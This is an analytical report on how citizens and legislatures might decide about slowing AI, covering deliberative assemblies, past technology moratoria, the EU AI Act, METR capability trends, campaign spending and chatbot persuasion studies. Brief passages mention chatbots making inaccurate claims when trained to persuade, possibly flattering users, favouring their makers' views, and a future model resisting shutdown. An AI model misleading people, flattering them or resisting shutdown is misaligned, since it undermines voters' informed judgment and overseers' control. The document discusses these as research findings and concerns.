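Another approach is to let far more people take part. In September 2025 Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, and the consultancy Reaktor used letters, advertisements and events to invite Finns to discuss AI in public services on the website Voxit. Participants could agree with, disagree with or skip short statements, and propose their own. In total, 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements. They agreed on many points. For example, of those who voted on each statement, 96 percent wanted the right to know what data AI had collected about them, and 92 percent rejected the idea that political decision-makers know enough about AI. Sitra used the results to write a rulebook for AI in public services.

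The Finnish discussion was closer to a large, open poll than to an assembly. More than 1,000 people voted on only one statement, and only about half voted on more than 20. The organizers wanted a broad range of Finns but did not seek a representative sample. The results also depended on the method of analysis. Voxit's software put 81 percent of the people it could classify into an "AI-cautious" group, while an analyst using another method found 38 percent optimists, 38 percent skeptics and 24 percent critical adopters.

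The organizers also controlled the agenda. Participants wanted to say more about AI's effects on society and democracy, but moderators removed many statements on those subjects to keep the discussion on public services. They might well have removed a statement calling for Finland to push for slower AI development.

The Collective Intelligence Project reaches more countries with its Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions online and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, or about 16 per country. They were recruited through Prolific and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, about half wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them, and 3.7 percent wanted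 an AI to. This somewhat supports Lafont, though the question didn't mention assemblies.

### Should AI help people decide about AI?

Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and pay are expensive. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that language models could make much larger discussions affordable by summarizing and translating comments and keeping people civil. It says the models should have no role in formal decisions.

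The "Habermas Machine," which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, acts as a mediator. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts several statements that the group might accept and predicts how each person would rank them. The participants criticize the most promising draft, and the system revises it. Participants often preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

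Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that argue on people's behalf. In their experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways:

1. They argued for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents.
2. An agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
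3. A single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy on its own.

Participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 out of 10 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself, or about half. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. No participant talked to another person, so the experiment can't show how an agent compares with a real assembly.

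The researchers also ran simulations in which the agents represented invented people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people seldom agree that easily, which is a good reason not to replace them with simulated citizens. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget in nearly 6,000 more discussions. The invented people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on any of the four rival models.

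If citizens used agents like these to decide whether Anthropic or Google may train a larger model, one of those companies might well be supplying the agents. Even without deliberate bias, the models' answers favor some views over others. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of 88 countries and found that some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth.

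AI summaries can also lose unusual opinions. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which describe a problem in one immigrant neighborhood. An AI summarizer might file these under "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such tools preserve dissent as well as human summarizers do, and thinks public deliberations should not use tools that fail. Revel and Pénigaud think AI can help people find common ground but say that making the results binding is dangerous.

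AI translation and captions seem fairly safe, because bilingual participants can catch mistakes. An AI summary of public comments on whether to restrict AI is much riskier. At the least, people who aren't paid by AI companies should also summarize a sample of those comments, so that legislators can compare the two summaries.

### Plans for a global assembly

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes three stages for consulting the whole world. First, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots, which each reach around a billion people a month, to ask users what AI should and should never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Next, people would discuss the issues online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly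 that could ratify, change or replace the draft.

Landemore accepts that a document based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, which the later stages are meant to correct if time allows. The final constitution would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly against a government. It might put pressure on AI companies over many years, but it wouldn't authorize or stop a training run.

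In their September essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang give a global assembly a more specific purpose. They argue that countries in a slowdown need a witness they all find credible. Evaluators who are engaged by the AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds couldn't reassure a rival government. The independent assembly they propose might do better, but Beijing and Washington would first have to trust its organizers.

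Organizers have shown that a global assembly can at least meet. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) mentions one on climate and food security that had just finished its international sessions in March. Global assemblies on AI are still mainly plans. Democracy Without Borders describes a coalition that hoped to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect community assemblies to the United Nations' talks on AI, launched its proposals at the first of those talks in July 2026. In September, it was still working out how to run the assemblies.

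Berliner argues in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy* that politicians' ignorance of what people want only partly explains why they don't respond to it, so collecting more opinions will often change little.

An assembly would also be too slow for an emergency, such as an AI system spreading through computer networks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could instead meet beforehand to limit what officials may do, and afterward to review whether officials acted legitimately. Members could then take their time even if AI development didn't slow down.

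### Do the losers accept a fair decision?

Whatever a country decides about superintelligence, millions of people will dislike the result. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it anyway "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to increase it in an experiment with 181 people. The participants considered proposals about work, including a $30 federal minimum wage, and then all saw decisions they had opposed. Some had first used an interactive chart where they could hear people with different opinions describe their experiences. This group rated the decisions as more legitimate than the other participants did and had more trust and respect for the other side, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with it. The decisions were easy to accept because they had no real effects.

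In a large set of experiments published in 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill her children is unlikely to accept its development only because the assembly was civil and balanced, and someone whose husband is waiting for a cure may feel the same way about a pause.

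How the government responds to an assembly's advice also affects people who weren't there. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, published in 2023. Compared with an ordinary decision by elected representatives, a mini-public increased political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full and reduced support when the government didn't adopt them. Congress could therefore lose public support by convening an assembly on AI and ignoring it, so it has good reason to decide how it will respond before convening one.

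## How long have legislatures taken to decide on new technologies?

A citizens' assembly can finish its work in a few weekends, but turning its advice into law usually takes much longer. Ireland took about two years to go from its assembly's first meeting to a new abortion law, even though the country had long debated abortion. When a technology is new, legislators also have to learn what it is and guess what it will do. In the cases below, they took from under eight months to more than eight years.

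| Technology and place | First use | Inquiry | First rules | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, United States | 1973 | 1974–1975 | 1976 (guidelines for federally funded research) | Relaxed from 1979 |
| Gene splicing, Cambridge, Massachusetts | By 1976 | 1976–1977 | 1977 | 1981, to cover companies |
| IVF and embryo research, Britain | 1978 (first birth) | 1982–1984 | 1990 | 2001 and 2008 |
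| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | After the law | 2011–2014 | 2015 | None |
| GM crops, Switzerland | Never grown commercially | 2007–2012 | 2005 (a five-year moratorium) | Extended five times, now to 2030 |
| AI, European Union | Before 2021 | 2018–2020 | 2024 | 2026 |

### The scientists who stopped their own research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by splicing together pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with those of a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned to warn him about putting such a virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg dropped the experiment, but in 1973 other researchers found an easier way to splice genes, and scientists began to worry again. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists worldwide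 to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a presidential bioethics commission, found no known violations of this voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. On the day the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules. The NIH published full guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's committee called for the pause.

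The guidelines applied only to research with federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, and in early 1977 most people involved thought a law was inevitable. None of the bills passed. By the early 1980s the experiments had caused no disasters, and concern about them had faded.

The guidelines also relied on scientists to understand and report what they were doing. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco broke the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and started again, though the carrier turned out to be safe. Even though the field had few laboratories and a single main funder, the public learned of the mistake only six months later, from a reporter at *Science*.

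Critics of Asilomar objected to its agenda, which the organizers limited to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. A few months later, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private, because they alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that there was too little time for more and that a debate about ethics might have prevented any agreement on safety.

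He was probably right that the narrow agenda made agreement easier, but the social questions then had to wait. In June 1980, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter that no government body was properly addressing the ethics of genetic engineering. The next month Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, in violation of the rules. The NIH committee did not set up a group to work out how to review such treatments until 1984. Similarly, if companies paused AI training for safety reasons, their engineers might use the time well, but everyone else could still be no closer to deciding who should own superintelligence, or whether anyone should build it.

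The moratorium on recombinant DNA research helped start a public debate, because many people learned about gene splicing only when scientists were worried enough to stop. It was not the debate most scientists had wanted. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes years of angry hearings, town meetings and attempts to have courts forbid the research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for much of that time, saw the conflict as a threat to the relationship between science and society.

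### How did Cambridge decide in under eight months?

The most successful of those local debates was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a gene-splicing laboratory. The city council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council extended the moratorium by three months.

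The council also asked for a review board of citizens. Some people wanted the board to include a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) told the council that he had rejected this idea because he expected supporters and opponents to become antagonists. He instead chose residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. They spent about 100 hours questioning scientists from both sides.

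The board recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions. The council unanimously accepted all of its proposals in February 1977, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Laboratories had to follow the NIH guidelines and some extra rules, the city prohibited the most hazardous experiments, and a permanent committee of five would oversee the work. After his proposal for a complete ban failed, Mayor Alfred Vellucci voted for the board's proposals but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work, The Harvard Crimson reported.

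The process took seven and a half months from the first hearing to the law. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn enough about a technical subject to make sensible rules for it, and that a legislature can follow their advice quickly. But the board had important advantages. It could build on the NIH's guidelines, which had taken two years to prepare, and it had a narrow question about a few laboratories. The city could also enforce its rules, but only within the city limits. One councilor said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in basements in Belmont, a neighboring town.

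### Embryos and the 14-day rule

Britain took much longer to legislate on human embryos. In 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new science. The committee reported in 1984, but Parliament didn't pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until November 1990.

The British public had largely accepted IVF, but the difficult question was whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on embryos that nobody was going to implant. Some people thought an embryo was a person from fertilization, while others saw a cluster of cells that could help doctors understand infertility and inherited disease. No compromise about when life begins could have satisfied both groups, so the committee instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo.

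The Warnock committee recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization and making it a crime to continue any longer. Around day 15 a faint line called the primitive streak appears, from which the body begins to form. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to describe it as one particular individual, and it has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. Warnock also wanted a fixed number of days because anyone could count them, while a vague rule about development would leave scientists arguing over what stage an embryo had reached.

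The 14-day rule made agreement possible because people could support it for different reasons. Scientists gave up almost nothing, since they couldn't keep embryos alive in the laboratory for two weeks. Worried legislators could vote for a strict limit, a licensing authority and criminal penalties. The rule didn't win over committed opponents of embryo research, who got very little from it, and three of the committee's 16 members dissented from allowing any such research.

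Members of Parliament needed the extra years to decide on embryo research. In February 1985 they voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned nearly all of it, but opponents kept the bill from becoming law. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Most of the change came from members who hadn't voted in 1985, when fewer than half took part. The number against research fell by only 45. Between the votes, scientists explained their work to members, and doctors began to show that they could test embryos for serious inherited diseases. The research had some oversight during this time because two medical organizations had set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985.

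The law later made it easier to decide on mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the small structures that power a cell, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors put the mother's main DNA into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has a tiny amount of DNA from a third person.

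In 2008 the UK Parliament allowed ministers to permit mitochondrial donation later if both houses approved. From 2011 the fertility regulator carried out a series of scientific reviews. It also organized workshops, a survey and an open consultation, and a separate ethics council reported in 2012. The government published draft rules in 2014 and received roughly 1,850 responses. Most were hostile, but the respondents were self-selected, as in the 2003 "GM Nation?" debate on GM crops. Ministers went ahead, and in February 2015 the House of Commons approved the rules by 382 to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births from the treatment.

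This decision took about four years from the first review, half as long as the one on embryos. Parliament had to answer only one question, and it already had a regulator that people trusted. It also decided before any British clinic had used the treatment.

An AI equivalent of the 14-day rule would be harder to write. The obvious candidate is a limit on the computing power that companies use to train a model, which inspectors could also check. But developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, whereas embryos always develop at the same rate. Even the 14-day rule became controversial once it began to constrain researchers. In 2016 scientists kept embryos alive for 13 days, and in 2024 Britain's regulator recommended doubling the limit to 28 days.

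### Switzerland keeps buying time

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains that the moratorium doesn't apply to field trials or to the sale of GM food. The government also set up a 12-million-franc research program on the risks and benefits of GM plants to accompany the moratorium. Supporters of an AI pause often propose a similar process, in which people wait for a fixed time, study the question and then decide.

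The research still wasn't ready as the five-year moratorium neared its end, so in July 2009 the Swiss government announced in *GMO-free agriculture* that it was seeking an extension to "win time" to develop the scientific basis. In 2012 the program's researchers concluded that the GM plants they had studied posed no greater risk to health or the environment than ordinary ones, although Swiss farmers would gain little from growing them. Parliament extended the moratorium again that December.

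The Swiss parliament has now extended the country's genetic engineering moratorium five times. When it passed the fourth extension, to the end of 2025, it told the government to propose rules for newer breeding methods by mid-2024, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. Those methods include gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from another species. The government missed the deadline and then planned to present a bill in early 2026, Swissinfo reported. The lower house voted 153 to 42 for another extension, again to gain time, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The upper house agreed in June 2025 with no votes against. The moratorium, which voters approved for five years, is now due to last until at least the end of 2030, which would bring its total length to 25 years.

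Researchers learned more during that time, but Swiss legislators made no permanent decision. One reason is that the research addressed safety, while many Swiss people cared more about keeping their farming distinctive. Another is that waiting had few drawbacks for them, because farmers weren't eager to grow genetically engineered crops and shoppers weren't asking for them. The technology also changed. The Swiss Academy of Sciences points out that gene editing has blurred the distinction between genetic engineering and ordinary breeding, so legislators would have had to revisit even a firm decision from 2010.

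Still, the Swiss moratorium can fairly be called democratic. Each extension required a new vote in parliament, without which the moratorium would have expired. Opponents could also have forced a referendum on any extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but nobody did, so the Swiss seem fairly content to keep postponing the decision.

A pause that doesn't need renewing can last much longer than planned, as happened with American research on fetuses. In 1974 Congress stopped funding most of it until a national commission could report, which was supposed to take four months. The commission recommended allowing much of the research, with a special board to review the difficult cases. As Cook-Deegan recounts, the board lost its budget in 1980 and nobody replaced it. Federal rules still required the board's approval for IVF research, so the government couldn't fund any. The government could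 block funding just by leaving the board empty, so no official had to defend a ban. Congress didn't change the rules until 1993, and in the budget for 1996 it again banned federal funding for much embryo research.

Private clinics carried on in the meantime without federal money, and the government lost its best means of influencing them. Cook-Deegan writes that people sometimes use "moratorium" to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban." Someone who sincerely wants time to decide about AI should therefore favor a pause that ends on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone might reasonably want development forbidden until legislators vote to allow it. That would be safer if they are right, but they should call it a prohibition.

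### The EU's AI Act and Collingridge's dilemma

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and light rules or none for most others. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Because a chatbot can write a poem, a cover letter or a computer virus, it didn't fit well into a draft organized by use. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The law came into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months after the proposal.

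Much of the EU's AI Act still doesn't apply. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In May 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The first of the standards came out in October. The law will therefore take full effect more than seven years after it was proposed.

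The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2026, so the delay affects frontier AI less than it might seem. But it shows how unevenly legislatures work, since the EU took more than three years to agree on the law and only about six months to agree to postpone part of it. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

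The dilemma that Amodei mentions comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change early on, before anyone knows what needs changing, but has become hard to change by the time its problems are clear. For example, a town planning a road through an empty field can easily move the route, but nobody knows yet where the traffic jams will be. By the time the jams appear, houses built along the road make it hard to move.

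The EU's AI Act shows the drawbacks of legislating both early and late. If legislators had finished in 18 months, they would have passed a law with almost nothing in it about chatbots. Because they took longer, they could add a chapter to cover them, but by then companies had a popular product to defend. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the new rules in late 2023, partly to protect European developers.

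A slowdown could lengthen the period when a technology's effects are visible but it can still be changed. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting was the answer, though. He advised governments to keep their options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. This advice is sensible for a chatbot, but it gives a government reason to forbid a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

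### How much would AI improve while a legislature decided?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which allows a rough comparison. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and that most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

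If a legislature takes *T* months to act and the doubling time is *d* months, the number of doublings in that period is *T*/*d*. For the 39 months from the proposal of the AI Act until it came into force, that gives

39 / 3.6 ≈ 10.8,

or about 11 doublings. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to 12 months, there would be only about three. The other decisions work out as follows.

| Process | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 12 months |
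|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, first hearing to law | 7.5 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Gene splicing, call for a pause to NIH guidelines | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 11 | 3 |
| Mitochondrial donation, first review to final vote | 48 | 13 | 4 |
| AI Act, proposal to full effect | 87 | 24 | 7 |
| Embryos, Warnock's appointment to the Act | 100 | 28 | 8 |

If a legislature began work today, with the time horizon at 27 hours, and took as long as the EU did, the horizon would double eleven times before the legislature finished. That is an increase of about 2,000 times, so models could then handle tasks that take a person about 27 years of full-time work. With a 12-month doubling time, the horizon would double three times, an eightfold increase, and the tasks would take a person about five weeks. A legislator could plausibly learn about a model with a five-week horizon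 in one hearing and find the next model much the same.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last another three years. The trend also didn't hold while the AI Act was being passed. METR estimated a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the EU's legislators worked through five or six doublings, and even that was enough to disrupt their draft.

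The measurements are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, which would turn 11 doublings into 10 to 12. The horizons of particular models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could more than double or halve them.

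Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law also doesn't become half as useful each time the horizon doubles. A rule on who is liable when an AI system injures someone could last through many doublings, while a list of dangerous abilities to test for might be out of date after two.

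Still, the comparison gives some idea of how large a slowdown would have to be. Moving from a 3.6-month to a 12-month doubling time means cutting the speed of progress to 30 percent. If a laboratory with a 12-month lead did that while its rivals kept their pace, they would catch up after

12 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 17 months,

which is less than half the time the EU needed. So a slowdown among democracies alone could cover a decision like Cambridge's but not one like the AI Act. Anthropic's six-week delay comes to less than half a doubling.

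Legislatures can also decide faster by settling the procedure in advance. Britain's Parliament decided in 2008 who would review mitochondrial donation and how members would vote on it, years before the treatment was ready. Congress could pass a law now that names the agency to test frontier models, lists the results that would stop further training, and requires Congress to vote within 90 days on whether training can restart. Ninety days is shorter than one doubling time, even at the current pace.

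## Who would shape opinion and law during a slowdown?

If Congress had 90 days to decide whether AI training could restart, companies and campaigners could spend that time lobbying its members and trying to persuade voters. Rich donors could buy advertising, chatbots could promote their makers' interests, and Congress could let the deadline pass without deciding. People might also learn less about AI if they had fewer new models to try.

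### What did campaign money buy in 2026?

The November 3 midterm elections were the first large test of AI money in American politics. Much of that money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts their spending for or against AI at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses another tracker, which had recorded $72.3 million by November 6. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules.

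| Group | What it wants | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national law overriding the states' | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Lost all three competitive races it entered, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier AI | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
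| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Less power for AI companies | Democratic donors, teachers' unions, tech workers | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Nine of the ten candidates opposed by the two groups in the last row were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that swing. Public First's results also suggest that a candidate's party mattered more than AI did. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say it is unclear how much AI affected the results. Their caution is fairly convincing because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which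 would have liked to claim a victory.

Win rates can mislead too. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed success in about 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million opposing or supporting Alex Bores, a coauthor of New York's AI safety law, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The industry's donors helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

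Sledge reports that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The midterms are therefore weak evidence of how well a big advertising campaign against a pause would work. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so a two-year slowdown would give both sides another election to spend on.

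The totals also leave out nonprofits, which often don't have to name their donors. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) suggests that the recorded pro-AI spending is probably only a small part of the total. The other side's money may be undercounted too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though it barred the group from spending that money on elections. Voters who hear from both networks are often hearing from AI investors and employees on both sides.

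Companies may have more influence on the text of a law than on who gets elected, because few voters follow how laws are drafted. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. The leak let critics attack the draft, and within seven weeks members of Congress had put forward stronger bills, but future drafts may not leak.

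Both sides can also pay for polls. A company could ask Americans whether they want to fall behind China, a safety group could ask whether they want untested superintelligence, and large majorities would probably say no to both. Neither result should count for much until a pollster with no stake in the answer finds the same thing.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 suggest that chatbots can be more persuasive than most advertising. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. In an average setup designed to persuade, people moved 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, people moved 15.9 points.

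The most persuasive models used many factual claims, but about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setup, compared with 16 percent on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, a larger gain than tailoring messages to each person produced. Part of the change in opinion remained a month later.

In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during three elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The effects in Canada and Poland in 2025 were about 10 points. Voters there may have had less settled opinions of the candidates than Americans had of Trump.

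Opinions about slowing AI are probably easier to change than opinions about Trump, since few people have heard the best arguments for or against a slowdown. However, the participants in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. A campaign would have to get people to talk to its chatbot, which is harder than showing them an advertisement. The companies that own popular chatbots already have that audience.

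### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

A chatbot that explains how a carbon tax works may change a person's opinion for the better without manipulating them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on the right answer. It uses deliberative polls, with their balanced briefings and mixed groups, as the standard.

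The method compares the average change in opinion on each proposal in a deliberative poll with the average change among people who discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. If deliberation increased support for nuclear power and reduced support for a universal basic income, a chatbot with a similar influence should do the same.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including Meta's first forum on chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which was told to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with their model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

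Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. A relationship this strong would turn up by chance only once or twice in 100 experiments. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the policy discussion itself seems to have caused the shift. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

However, the average gap between Republicans and Democrats was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots are more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell people what they want to hear, but they haven't tested this explanation.

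These results are reassuring about ordinary conversations with the models of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about conversations on frontier AI, because none of the 65 proposals was about slowing it down. A chatbot's maker has the most to gain from a biased answer on that subject, and Hewitt and colleagues say that any departure from the standard that benefits the maker would be especially worrying. Nobody can run the test on a slowdown yet, because no deliberative poll has covered one. If somebody held such a poll, an outside auditor could check whether Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini move people in the same direction as balanced discussion does.

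### Do people learn about AI by using it?

OpenAI has long argued that people learn about AI from experience. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that gradually releasing increasingly powerful systems would let people and institutions understand what was happening and experience the benefits and drawbacks. On this view, a slowdown would keep the public ignorant, because people can't form a sensible opinion of AI systems they have never used.

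This is partly true. A teacher who has marked essays written by a chatbot knows something that no briefing paper could have taught her. New abilities also attract attention, and legislators took AI much more seriously after the incidents of summer 2026.

But schools, hospitals and offices would still have the existing models during a slowdown in the development of new ones. They are still learning how to use them, and that can take a long time. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories didn't get the full benefit of electric motors until about four decades after the first power stations opened. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and leaving everything else where it was. By using the technology they already had, they learned to rearrange the factory around many small motors.

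A slowdown in *releases* would be much worse for public learning than a slowdown in development. Suppose a law delayed every release by six months but let companies train at full speed. If the length of the tasks that models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, the companies' private models could handle tasks about three times as long as those the public could try. People would be forming opinions about AI from models a generation behind the ones companies were using. Slower training keeps that gap small and fits Altman's own case for gradual change.

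Using AI teaches people about only some of its effects. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot learns that it saves time and sometimes invents facts, but not whether a future model would resist being shut down or how the technology is affecting other people's jobs. The public depends on published tests and statistics for those questions, which a slowdown needn't interrupt.

### Congress after the September calls

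Congress was already considering AI bills when Dario Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown in September. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy wanted an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no vote was scheduled on any of the three proposals. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

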